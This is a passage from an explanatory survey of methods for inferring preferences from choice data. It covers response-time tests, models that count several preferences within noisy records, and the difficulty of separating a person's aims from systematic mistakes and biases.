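The analyst never needs to know how many seconds correspond to a given difference, only that the order is right. Suppose that Ann and Beth each choose tea 60 times and coffee 40 times:

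| Choices made within | Ann: tea / coffee | Beth: tea / coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 / 5 | 5 / 20 |
| 2 seconds | 40 / 15 | 30 / 33 |
| 3 seconds | 50 / 32 | 50 / 38 |
| any time | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

If tea also leads at every cut-off in between, Ann's record reveals a preference for tea. Between two and three seconds she chose coffee 17 times and tea 10 times, but the condition applies to the running totals. Beth's record reveals no preference, because coffee leads early and tea leads at the end.

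An analyst using the theorem can never rank the less frequently chosen option strictly higher, because the last cut-off includes all the choices. For the tea drinker with the average of −0.2, the analyst avoids wrongly ranking tea first but can't conclude that coffee is better without knowing how much larger the utility difference is in a one-second choice than in a two-second one.

An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can use the condition and still identify the same preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that data satisfy the condition for the higher-utility option whenever they come from a symmetric model with this link to response times, or from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or narrowing thresholds. The condition still holds if response times contain extra randomness, as long as that randomness is unrelated to the utility differences. These results apply to true probabilities,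 so a small sample of choices can fail the condition by chance.

The theorem also applies to cycles. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time. Average utilities can't form a cycle, so if all three majorities pass the strict test, no random utility model can explain her data. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times to analyze two datasets and concludes that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations are genuine. This conflicts with the evidence from repeated choices, which mostly favored errors or changing rankings. A changing ranking like the professor's couldn't explain the new result, because her average utilities are transitive too. However, the new result relies on the link between speed and utility, which the earlier tests didn't need.

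### Predicting choices between options never compared

If noise is symmetric, choice frequencies are enough to rank two options that a person has chosen between. If she also chooses faster when the utility difference is larger, response times can help rank options she has never compared. Suppose she chooses chocolate over crackers in 80 of 100 trials, and nuts over crackers in 70 of 100. Because noise is symmetric, the utility difference between chocolate and crackers is above its average in half of the trials, and those are her 50 fastest choices of chocolate. Her 50th fastest time is therefore how long she takes when the difference is average, and the same holds for nuts. If that time is 1.5 seconds for chocolate and 2.5 seconds for nuts, the average difference is larger for chocolate, so she prefers chocolate to nuts.

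The formula in the published theorem gives this time as the $1/(2p)$ quantile of her response times when she chose the better option, where $p$ is the fraction of choices in which she picked it. For chocolate, $p$ is 0.8, so this time is longer than 62.5% of her response times when she chose chocolate. Comparing averages or medians instead could give the wrong ranking.

Fechnerian noise is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair of options, as in the logit model. Under this assumption, choice frequencies alone would rank chocolate above nuts, because she chooses chocolate over crackers more often than nuts over crackers. With response times, one can also predict how often she would choose chocolate over nuts. The prediction is the share of all chocolate-or-crackers trials in which she chose chocolate within 2.5 seconds, the time found for nuts. If she did so in 68 of the 100 trials,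 the prediction is 68%.

The 2021 version of *Time will tell* tests these methods on snack choices from an earlier study by Clithero. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that the method correctly predicted 80.7% of choices between snacks it had not compared directly. The predicted frequencies were off by 23.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for Clithero's drift-diffusion model.

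Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then analyzed two experiments with lotteries. In the first, 60 people chose from each of 20 pairs of lotteries 48 times. Eight of the pairs included the same reference lottery, and the researchers used those eight pairs to predict choices in the other twelve. In the second, 30 people in a brain scanner chose from each possible pair of five lotteries 20 times, and each lottery served as the reference in turn. The table compares the response-time method with four standard models that assume a formula for utility and a distribution of noise.

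| Experiment | Choices predicted: response times | Choices predicted: standard models | Average error in frequencies: response times | Average error in frequencies: standard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 20 pairs | 76% | 55–60% | 21 points | 14–38 points |
| 30 people, 10 pairs | 72% | 51–59% | 26 points | 19–40 points |

The response-time method clearly predicted more choices than the standard models, but response times may not account for all of the gain. The method also doesn't assume a fixed formula for utility, and the standard models may have done poorly because their formulas were bad. When the researchers predicted frequencies, which requires Fechnerian noise, some standard models did better and others worse. Results also varied widely between individuals, with the share of correct predictions in the scanner experiment ranging from 33% to 100%.

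All of these tests assume symmetric noise, so they don't test the general theorem under asymmetric noise, where it would matter most. Better predictions couldn't validate the theorem there, because someone who correctly ranked coffee above tea for the tea drinker, and predicted her choices from that ranking, would be wrong 60% of the time.

### One answer from each of many people

Few data sets from outside the laboratory record the same person making the same choice many times. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) therefore applies the theorem to surveys in which many people answer each question once. The utility differences then vary between people instead of occasions, and the result concerns the group's average. This requires comparing utility between people and assuming that everyone's response speed depends on utility in the same way.

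They also prove a result for comparing groups, such as women and men. It uses the share of each group that has chosen $x$ by a given time, minus the share that has chosen $y$. If this figure is at least as high for women as for men at every time, then the average utility difference in favor of $x$ is at least as large for women as for men.

In a test of the method, 1,102 people in the United Kingdom were asked questions with known or expected answers. When one line was 2% shorter than another, 49% of people identified the longer line and the method was inconclusive. With differences of 4% to 10%, between 67% and 97% were right, and the method always picked the longer line. It also showed a stronger preference for giving to people's favorite charity than to their least favorite. Among Conservatives, 16% would donate to their own party and 11% to Labour. A standard test found this difference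 significant, but the method did not detect it.

The same survey shows that using response times doesn't remove framing effects. Participants chose between a policy that would certainly prevent a third of the deaths from a disease and one with a one-third chance of preventing them all. 76% chose the uncertain policy when the question described deaths, but only 26% did when it described lives saved. *Time will tell* suggests that response times might show which frame brings out the true preference. In this survey, the method revealed a preference for the uncertain policy under one frame and for the certain policy under the other. The researchers assigned the frames at random, so the two groups should have had the same preferences on average. At least one of the revealed preferences was therefore an effect of the wording.

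In a second survey, 1,202 people answered 22 questions on topics such as gender quotas and redistribution. On almost 40% of the questions, a test of choice frequencies found a significant difference between groups that the response-time method contradicted. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some respondents gave socially acceptable answers, for instance women who oppose gender quotas but feel they should support them. If these women hesitate before answering, their response times could reveal this pressure. But the method finds a difference only if the confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap at any cut-off, so it will also miss some real differences, as it may have done with the Conservatives.

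Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times to examine survey questions about happiness, where respondents pick a level on a scale. Their data support the assumptions of the usual statistical models for some common questions but not for others.

### Fast choices for other reasons

A choice can be fast because one kind of information reaches the chooser first. Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage* reports an experiment with 79 young adults who had fasted for four hours before choosing between snacks. Taste began to influence their decisions after about 400 milliseconds, and healthfulness took twice as long.

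Suppose the canteen customer takes cake at 55 of 100 lunches, usually fast, because she notices its taste before she thinks about her health. Cake leads at every cut-off, so the theorem ranks it above fruit, even if she regrets it every time. An impulse can therefore create the appearance of a preference. If she takes cake at only 45 lunches but still chooses it faster, cake leads at early cut-offs and fruit leads at late ones. The theorem then gives no ranking, so the impulse can hide a preference for fruit.

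Effects of presentation can be short-lived too. Adding an option that is clearly worse than A often makes people more likely to choose A. In *Fast then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) found that this attraction effect disappears when people have time and incentives to revise their choices. An early choice of A may therefore reflect the other options offered rather than a strong preference.

Inattentive respondents also answer quickly. If they click at random, they add about equally to both options, which makes a real preference harder to detect but doesn't reverse it. If they always click the top answer, they inflate the count for whichever option is listed there, unless the survey varies the order. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani discard answers given in under a second and then the fastest 5% of the rest. They concede that these limits have no strong theoretical basis and justify them using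 their survey with known answers. The limits may remove careless clicking, but not an impulse that lasts for several seconds.

Some people answer faster than others. If older respondents take longer over every question and mostly choose $x$, the preference for $x$ will look weaker than it is. A researcher can estimate the effect of age and subtract it, or divide each person's time by her time on a control question. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani recommend such adjustments for applied work but left them out of their own surveys to avoid the suspicion that they had adapted the method to each question. When one person answers the same question many times, differences between people don't matter, but she may still speed up with practice or reach one button faster than the other.

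### Stated confidence

Instead of timing people, a researcher can ask how sure they are of each choice. The proof of the theorem still works if people are more confident when the utility difference is larger. The researcher first checks whether a person chose $x$ at least as often as $y$ among the choices she was most sure of, then gradually adds less confident choices, repeating the check each time.

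Response time and reported confidence probably carry some of the same information about preference. In an online survey, Liu and Netzer found that people who answered faster also expressed stronger approval of the answer they had selected. Approval differs somewhat from confidence, since someone can be certain that she likes one option only slightly more than another. If she has thought carefully about a near-tie and reports how certain she is of her ranking, her slight preference may look like a strong one.

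Confidence ratings don't depend on reading speed or reflexes, but they require an extra question, and people use rating scales differently. A five-point scale also gives only five cut-offs, and its top category may combine small and very large utility differences. The theorem requires the condition to hold at every size of difference, so meeting it at five cut-offs doesn't guarantee the ranking.

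People can also be confident in a choice that rests on a mistaken belief. Someone who is sure that closing a cookie banner rejects cookies will close it quickly and report high confidence, so a researcher using either measure would interpret her mistake as a strong preference.

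## One preference with errors, or several preferences

Repeated questions, varied framings and response times all require an experiment or unusually detailed records. Many analysts have only a list of choices from different menus. The pattern of contradictions in that list may still suggest whether they come from errors or a second preference, because errors tend to be scattered while a second preference produces the same kind of contradiction repeatedly.

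### Two extreme readings

Suppose a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. No single ranking explains both orders. One way to interpret them is to keep the ranking that explains the most choices and treat the other choices as errors, as in the Houtman-Maks index. Here, that means treating one of the two orders as an error.

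The opposite reading treats no choice as an error. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) looks for the smallest set of rankings such that every choice was the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. Two rankings are enough for this customer, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is plausible because frog's legs on a menu suggest a skilled chef, who is less likely to ruin a steak.

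A large enough set of rankings can explain any pattern of choices, since an analyst can give each option a ranking that puts it first. If a person chooses one option from every possible menu drawn from $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings always suffice. Kalai and colleagues prove that almost all patterns of choice need that many when $N$ is large. If two rankings are enough to explain a rich record of choices, the fit is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

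But the number of rankings is a poor guide to how complicated a person's reasons are. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, follows one simple rule. Explaining her choices by size alone takes three rankings if there are eight slices and ten if there are a thousand (the base-2 logarithm of the number of slices, rounded up). Kalai and colleagues admit that their approach is crude, and add that two rankings explain the restaurant customer well partly because it is easy to say when each applies.

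### Charging for each preference

*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) uses a larger version of the restaurant example to show how both readings fail when a record contains errors as well as several preferences. Each menu offers a random selection of at least two of ten main dishes. When frog's legs are on the menu, customers prefer the dishes that are hardest to cook, and otherwise they prefer the easiest. They choose by a logit rule, so they usually order their favorite but sometimes another dish.

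On average, the best single ranking leaves 53% of orders unexplained. Two rankings leave 7%, three leave 4% and four leave 0.5%. An analyst who allows only one ranking will conclude that the customers are erratic, although they mostly order what they like best, and will mispredict more than half of their future orders. Explaining every order takes about six rankings, by Liang's count, but then a middling dish that a customer ordered by mistake will appear to be her favorite.

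Liang's method charges a price for each ranking and chooses the number of rankings $k$ that minimizes

$$k+\lambda\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the number of choices that the best set of $k$ rankings leaves unexplained. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price, because an extra ranking is worth adding only if it explains more than $1/\lambda$ further choices. Suppose the price is 10% of the record. One ranking then costs 10% plus the 53% unexplained, or 63%. Two cost 20% + 7% = 27%, and three cost 30% + 4% = 34%, so the method reports two preferences. It gives the same answer at any price between about 3% and 46% of the record. At a high enough price it always returns a single ranking, and at a price below one choice it returns the smallest set that explains everything.

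### When the method finds the right number

Liang proves that the method finds the true number of preferences, $K$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of choices $n$ grows, provided that

$$p<\frac{1}{\lambda n}<d\,(1-p)^K.$$

The middle term is the price as a share of the record, and $p$ is an upper limit on the noise rate on any menu. The number $d$ measures how clearly the preferences differ in the data. For two preferences, $d$ is the number of pairs of contradictory choices the record would contain if nobody made errors, divided by $n$, with each choice used in at most one pair. For example, an order for steak from a menu with chicken on it contradicts an order for chicken from a menu with steak on it. For $K$ preferences, the pairs become groups of $K$ choices, each for a different option, with all the chosen options on all $K$ menus. No ranking can explain two choices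 from the same group, because it would have to put each of the two options above the other.

The two inequalities prevent opposite mistakes:

- Noise affects at most about $pn$ choices, so the true preferences leave no more than that unexplained. If the price is higher, adding rankings to explain the errors costs more than it saves.
- About $dn$ groups need all $K$ rankings, and each group escapes error with a probability of at least $(1-p)^K$. Removing a ranking leaves at least one more choice unexplained in every intact group. If the price is lower than this loss, removing a ranking doesn't pay.

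Since each group uses $K$ choices, $d$ can't exceed $1/K$. So even with perfectly distinct preferences, a suitable penalty exists only if the noise rate is below about 27% for two preferences, 11% for five and 6% for ten. No penalty works if $d$ is zero, which happens if one preference never governs a choice, if the preferences agree on every menu in the record, or if a smaller set of rankings would produce the same choices.

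The proof also gives an upper bound on the chance of counting too many preferences in a finite record. With 500 independent choices, a noise rate of 5% and a penalty of 10%, that chance is at most $e^{-2(0.05)^2\times 500}$, or about 8%. Liang gives no comparable bound for counting too few.

An analyst rarely knows $p$ or $d$, but can check how much the penalty can vary before the estimated number of preferences changes. If that number is right and the record is large, every penalty between $p$ and $d(1-p)^K$ should produce it. A narrow range suggests that the number is wrong or that the preferences barely differ relative to the noise.

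The method can report the same number of preferences over a wide range of penalties and still mislead. Suppose only three dishes exist and people pick at random from menus of two or three. If all four possible menus are equally common, the formulas in Liang's appendix imply that one ranking leaves 54% of choices unexplained, two leave 8% and three leave none. These figures are almost the same as the restaurant's, and the method reports two preferences whenever the penalty for each added preference is between 8% and 46%. Two opposite rankings explain every possible choice from a pair, so we can't detect random choice from small menus. With ten dishes and all menus equally common, any two rankings would leave at least 56% of random choices unexplained, compared with 7% in the restaurant.

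The condition on $p$ also excludes systematic mistakes. If a fifth of customers always order the first dish listed and regret it, their orders are as regular as orders based on a preference, and the method may well count this habit as a preference.

### Milk purchases by 500 households

*How many types are there?* (Crawford and Pendakur, 2013) divides consumers into the smallest number of types such that a single utility function explains the choices of everyone in a type. According to Liang, the data cover 500 Danish households and record the prices and quantities of six kinds of milk each household bought. Each household is observed for only one month, so the inconsistencies are between households. A single preference explained fewer than two-thirds of the purchases, and explaining all of them required five preferences.

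Liang reanalyzed these results with a penalty for each preference. The table shows how many households remain unexplained at each number of preferences, and which penalties lead to that number. Liang suggests setting the penalty slightly above the noise rate.

| Preferences | Households unexplained | Further households explained by adding the last preference | Price, as a share of the 500 households |
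|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | – | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6–20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6–10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6–3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | below 1.6% |

If an analyst expects a noise rate of about 5%, the method gives three preferences. Four would be right only if the noise rate were at most 3.6%, and five only if it were at most 1.6%. Liang concludes that the last two preferences are better understood as errors.

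The case against the fifth preference is strong, but choosing between two and three preferences requires knowing the noise rate, which can't be estimated from one observation per household. If the milk purchases were about as noisy as the choices in Birnbaum's study of gambles (4% to 13%), the method could give either number. Repeated purchases by the same households would give a better estimate of the noise rate.

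Calling the remaining purchases errors is also riskier for a population than for one person. The eight households that only a fifth preference explains may like different milk, and would probably buy it again next month. The method can't find a preference that explains fewer choices than the penalty for adding it. This matters if the aim is to serve everyone, including a minority of shoppers or annotators who disagree with the rest.

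### Why the preferences themselves stay hidden

Knowing how many preferences a person has isn't enough to identify them. Suppose she sometimes ranks fruit above cake above crisps, and at other times ranks cake above fruit above crisps. If we replace the second ranking with cake above crisps above fruit, the two rankings still explain all her choices, because the first explains every choice of fruit. So we can't tell from her choices whether she prefers fruit to crisps when she likes cake best.

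The same replacement works whenever an option comes first in one ranking and doesn't come last in another. Two rankings have no such option only if the first option in each is the last in the other. Three or more rankings always have one, because otherwise the first options of two rankings would both have to come last in a third. Liang therefore proves that no set of three or more preferences can be identified in this way, even from unlimited error-free choices.

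This result concerns which choices occur, not how often. Frequencies add information, but usually not enough to determine the exact share of people who hold a particular ranking. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, show that when people face different sets of options, observing one choice per person generally gives only a range for that share. Following the same people over time is one way to get exact shares.

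An analyst can try to recover the choice implications of the preferences instead of the preferences themselves. These are a list, for each menu, of the options that at least one preference would pick. In the restaurant, the fifth-hardest dish to cook on a menu of ten would be left off the list because it is nobody's favorite. To find the list, Liang penalizes each entry on it instead of each ranking. Penalizing each ranking favors sets of rankings that can explain as many different choices as possible, including choices that nobody would make.

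Liang proves that this method recovers the exact list in large records if each genuine combination of a menu and a choice is more common than all errors together. At a noise rate of 5%, this condition can hold for at most 18 combinations. The ten dishes form more than a thousand menus, so the noise rate would have to be below about 0.1%.

### Recording the context

The analyst can recover the preferences if the record includes the context of each choice and each context has only one preference. They can then learn a ranking for each context and merge contexts that have the same ranking. Liang's example has four groups of people, divided by sex and by whether they are over 65, and only age affects their preferences. The method penalizes each distinct preference and each unexplained choice. With enough data, it identifies that there are two preferences, what they are, and that men and women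 in the same age group share one.

Two of Liang's simulations show how much the number of preferences matters for prediction. Each used 20 choices among four options to predict 100 more, and was run ten times. In one simulation, a person had opposite preferences in two contexts. A single ranking predicted 47% of choices correctly, while Liang's method predicted 95% with a penalty of 10% and 78% with a penalty of 30%.

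In the other simulation, a person had the same preference in five contexts but made more errors. Fitting the choices in each context as closely as possible predicted 64% of choices correctly, while Liang's method predicted 77% with a penalty of 10% and 84% with a penalty of 30%. Someone who knew the true preference would have predicted about 86%. A high penalty therefore improved predictions when there was one preference but worsened them when there were two. These examples favor Liang's method because the data came from the kind of model it assumes.

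Real preferences seem to vary with context. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues in which just over 30% of people made choices that fit a single attitude to risk across six financial domains. The canteen customer may likewise have one preference for training days and another for rest days, and recording the type of day would reveal both.

But the method treats everything the analyst records as context the same way. If the data include which dish came with the set lunch, and she always keeps it, the method will report one preference for days when cake is the default and another for days when fruit is. Goldin and Reck would instead treat the default as a frame, and her choices fit either description.

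### Separating a mixture from noise

Some newer methods start from a model that already includes random choice. *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2020) looks for the largest share of the data that a model can explain. Suppose a model predicts that a person will choose fruit 80% of the time and cake 20%, but the person chooses fruit 60% of the time and cake 40%. The model can explain at most 75% of the data, made up of 60 points of fruit and 15 of cake. The other 25 points of cake are left over. If the model is a mixture of preferences, the variation it predicts counts as explained, and only the leftover part needs another explanation. The split depends on the model, however, and a more flexible model will leave less over.

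Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when total sales are enough to reveal the share of each type of buyer. They prove that they are enough in almost all cases if each type can be matched with a different option that it might choose, and never otherwise. Suppose a café sells bean burgers and beef burgers, vegans never buy beef, and other customers buy it 60% of the time. If 45% of the burgers sold are beef, 75% of customers are not vegan. An analyst who didn't know the 60% figure couldn't work this out from one day's totals. Under further conditions, observing choices on several occasions can reveal both the shares and how each type chooses.

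In *What Types are There?*, Cosaert (2019) addresses the harder problem of assigning people to types. Cosaert represents each person as a point and connects any two whose choices together violate the weak axiom. Each color stands for a type, so the smallest number of types that avoids these violations is the smallest number of colors needed to give connected points different colors. Often several colorings are possible, and Cosaert uses cluster analysis to choose between them. Because the method compares people only in pairs, the choices of three people of the same type could still form a longer cycle that violates GARP.

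*Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) rejects the idea that inconsistent comparisons are errors. It derives a ranking from every minimal set of comparisons that connects all the options, and interprets the spread of rankings as uncertainty within the person. With five options there are 125 such sets. A single mistyped comparison would appear in 50 of them, so the method can make one slip look like a substantial second view.

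Requiring a person with several aims to pick one option can also make her contradict herself. If one dish is tastier and another healthier, she may have no overall ranking of the two. In simulations with several conflicting utilities, *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) finds that allowing the answer that two options are incomparable leads to better predictions than always requiring a choice.

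One ranking with ties may describe many people's choices well enough. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people each faced 50 menus. For 100 of them, a single ranking fit at least 35 of the 50 choices, and the best-fitting ranking was usually unique. Allowing 15 errors is generous, though, because someone who used a second preference on 30% of the menus would also have passed, with those choices counted as errors.

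## Mistakes that repeat

The methods so far all rely on disagreement between two answers, two frames or two menus. A mistake that a person makes the same way every time produces no such disagreement, so these methods can't be used to detect it.

Suppose a canteen customer wants to eat as little sugar as possible. The canteen sells nuts with 4 grams of sugar, a cereal bar with 12, a slice of cake with 20 and a fruit smoothie with 30. She knows how much sugar each snack contains except the smoothie, which she believes has 8 grams. She therefore ranks nuts first, then the smoothie, the cereal bar and the cake, and always chooses by that ranking.

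Her choices pass every test in the previous sections. Her repeated answers always agree, so the agreement formula gives a noise rate of zero. A single ranking explains all her choices, so they contain no cycles and no sign of a second preference. Defaults don't sway her. She takes the smoothie over the cake quickly and confidently, because she thinks it saves her 12 grams. But given her aim, the smoothie should come last. She gets two of the six pairs wrong by choosing the smoothie over the cereal bar and the cake, and she will still get them wrong after a thousand repetitions.

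A stable bias can have the same effect. Evans and colleagues describe a person who divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. Every day, she will choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because she values tomorrow's $110 at $55. Like the investor who backs out on the day, she contradicts herself only if somebody also asks her well in advance. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because she values it at $3.44 and the $100 at $3.23.

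### Separating aims from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a better record of behavior wouldn't solve the problem. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into choices. The planner contains all the person's beliefs, biases and limitations. An analyst observes only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$, which is what the person does in each situation.

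For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behavior is therefore compatible with any aims. The table gives five accounts of the customer that fit her choices equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Which serves her better, smoothie or cereal bar? |
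|---|---|---|
| Little sugar | Picks what she believes is best, with one false belief | Cereal bar |
| Exactly what she chooses in each situation | Never makes a mistake | Smoothie |
| The opposite of what she chooses | Always picks the worst option | Cereal bar |
| Nothing in particular | Would make these choices whatever she wanted | Neither |
| A lot of sugar | Picks what she believes is worst, with one false belief | Smoothie |

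Some ambiguity about utility is harmless because only the order of the numbers matters, and some disappears when the analyst observes the person in more situations. More observation cannot remove this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. That includes what the customer would order after reading the smoothie's label and what she would answer if asked about her aims.

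Acting on her behalf without further assumptions is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the analyst does for her, she could have aims under which she loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case. With two snacks, the analyst can do no better than toss a coin.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Several accounts in the table look contrived, so an obvious response is to prefer the simplest one. This is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. They argue as follows:

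1. Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward function can get the person's behavior by adding a few instructions that apply one to the other. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.
2. Turning a description of the behavior into one of the three middle accounts in the table also takes only a few instructions, such as "give what she does a value of 1 and everything else 0". These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
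3. Reversing both the aims and the way she pursues them takes a few instructions too. The account in which she wants little sugar and the account in which she wants a lot are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible account is longer than a description of the behavior, because it must also specify how strong each bias is.

The first three steps are proofs, but they assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. The result would be false in a language designed so that a single 0 stands for the sensible account, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

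The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people judge irrational varies between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so a description of someone's behavior doesn't seem to determine her biases. They also cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This evidence makes a short rule for identifying biases unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

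Even without the argument's fourth step, simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible account, because if that account were among the simplest, its opposite would be about equally simple. Their lengths could still differ slightly, and an analyst who halves an account's probability for each extra bit could end up favoring one of them. But that difference would come from the programming language, not from anything the customer did. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either.

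### Assumptions and other data that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need assumptions about which aims are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The logit model includes one, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This excludes the accounts in which the customer seeks out what she likes least, but it also implies that the smoothie is her second-favorite snack. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle, that people prefer an option if they choose it under every frame, has the same effect.

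Data about how someone reached a decision can help identify their preferences when the decision alone is not enough. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one of his 990 possible hands would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, provided they could tell which part was the estimate.

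An analyst could ask the customer how much sugar the smoothie contains. Her answer of 8 grams would point to a false belief, if the analyst assumes that she is sincere and that sugar is what she cares about.

Weaker assumptions can still rule out some preferences without identifying a single one, as they did for the pension defaults. If the analyst assumes that the customer pursues her aims but may have misjudged one snack, only 10 of the 24 possible rankings remain, and at least half of the pairs in the ranking implied by her choices must be in the right order. If the analyst also knows that the smoothie is the only snack without a label, just four rankings remain. All four put nuts above the cereal bar and the cereal bar above cake, which settles the order of those three pairs, but the smoothie could be in any position.

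### A model of false beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues make explicit assumptions about how people err. They model people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, like the person who takes $100 today. Naive discounters expect to stick to their plans, while sophisticated ones foresee that they will give in.

For example, suppose a woman sets out for lunch. One branch of a doughnut shop is 2 steps away, a second branch is 3 steps away, and a vegetarian café is 5 steps away, past the second branch. A doughnut gives her 10 units of utility when she eats it and reduces her utility by 8 one step later. The café meal gives her 14 units one step after she arrives. She discounts any utility $d$ steps away by dividing it by $1+d$.

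At the start, the café is worth 14/7 = 2 to her, the nearer doughnut shop 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.33, and the farther one 0.9. If she is naive, she heads for the café. At the door of the farther doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café only 14/4 = 3.5, so she goes in. A sophisticated person would foresee this, and if she could avoid the shop by a detour of two extra steps, the café would be worth 14/9 = 1.56 to her and she would take the detour.

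A simple preference for doughnuts or for the café doesn't explain the naive walker's whole route. She would have gone to the nearer shop if she had just wanted a doughnut, and kept walking if she had just wanted the café. A model that allows only random noise has to treat part of the route as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues work backwards from such routes by Bayesian inference. Let $\theta$ stand for a complete description of a person: her utilities, her beliefs, how strongly she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. Then

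$$P(\theta\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The method starts with equal probabilities for all values within set limits, calculates how likely the observed route is under each description, and updates the probabilities. Noise in the model ranges from random choice to perfect maximization, so no modeled person seeks out the worst option. This assumption rules out the perverse accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which the observed route could not have done.

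Several explanations can still fit the same choice. The woman who stopped for a doughnut may not have known the nearer shop was open, or may like the second branch better. Someone who took the detour may have been avoiding temptation, or may have been heading to a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The output is then a probability for each explanation instead of a single preference.

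Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the relevant facts and had gone to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

In the second experiment, 71 people saw one route each, without this background, and wrote their own explanations. The model's three leading explanations for each route matched the judges', and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation explains the naive route only if the café is attractive enough to set out for but not enough to make the person walk past the doughnuts. In the example with numbers, the meal must be worth between about 9 and 24 units.

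In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by taking the detour. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so too. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The match with the judges is limited evidence for the first model. The judges' 54% has a reported margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model shares their assumptions, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such models.

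### Showing people their own contradictions

A researcher can ask people which of their choices were mistakes, instead of modeling their errors. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between safe and risky retirement investments. They presented the same investments in seven frames. For example, one frame showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, while another showed the equivalent single chance of 25%.

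The students then saw pairs of their own choices that contradicted each other across frames. For each pair, they said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. They could change either choice, both or neither. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or decline to. The researchers also included consistent pairs as placebos. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure.

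These 237 students changed their choices to remove a contradiction between frames 46.0% of the time. When their choices formed a cycle, they agreed to rank the options 72.9% of the time. They changed their choices in 1.9% of the placebos. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, contradictions between frames fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

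One kind of contradiction was as common after students reconsidered their choices as before, at a rate of about 14%. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option. For these students, having given up a sure thing may be a real reason to choose differently.

On average, students revised toward the riskier investment, but they may not have come to like risk more. When Benjamin and colleagues fitted a random utility model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% and average risk aversion showed no clear change. Their explanation, which depends on the model being right, is that most students preferred the risky investments all along and had chosen some of the safe ones by mistake. The students did not systematically revise toward the choices they had made in simpler frames, so no frame could substitute for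 having them reconsider.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people directly about the principles, with real money at stake. Participants first decided whether they wanted certain rules to determine their choices between lotteries. Under the rule for transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Six rules each matched a standard choice axiom, and six control rules required the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves. If their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict in place.

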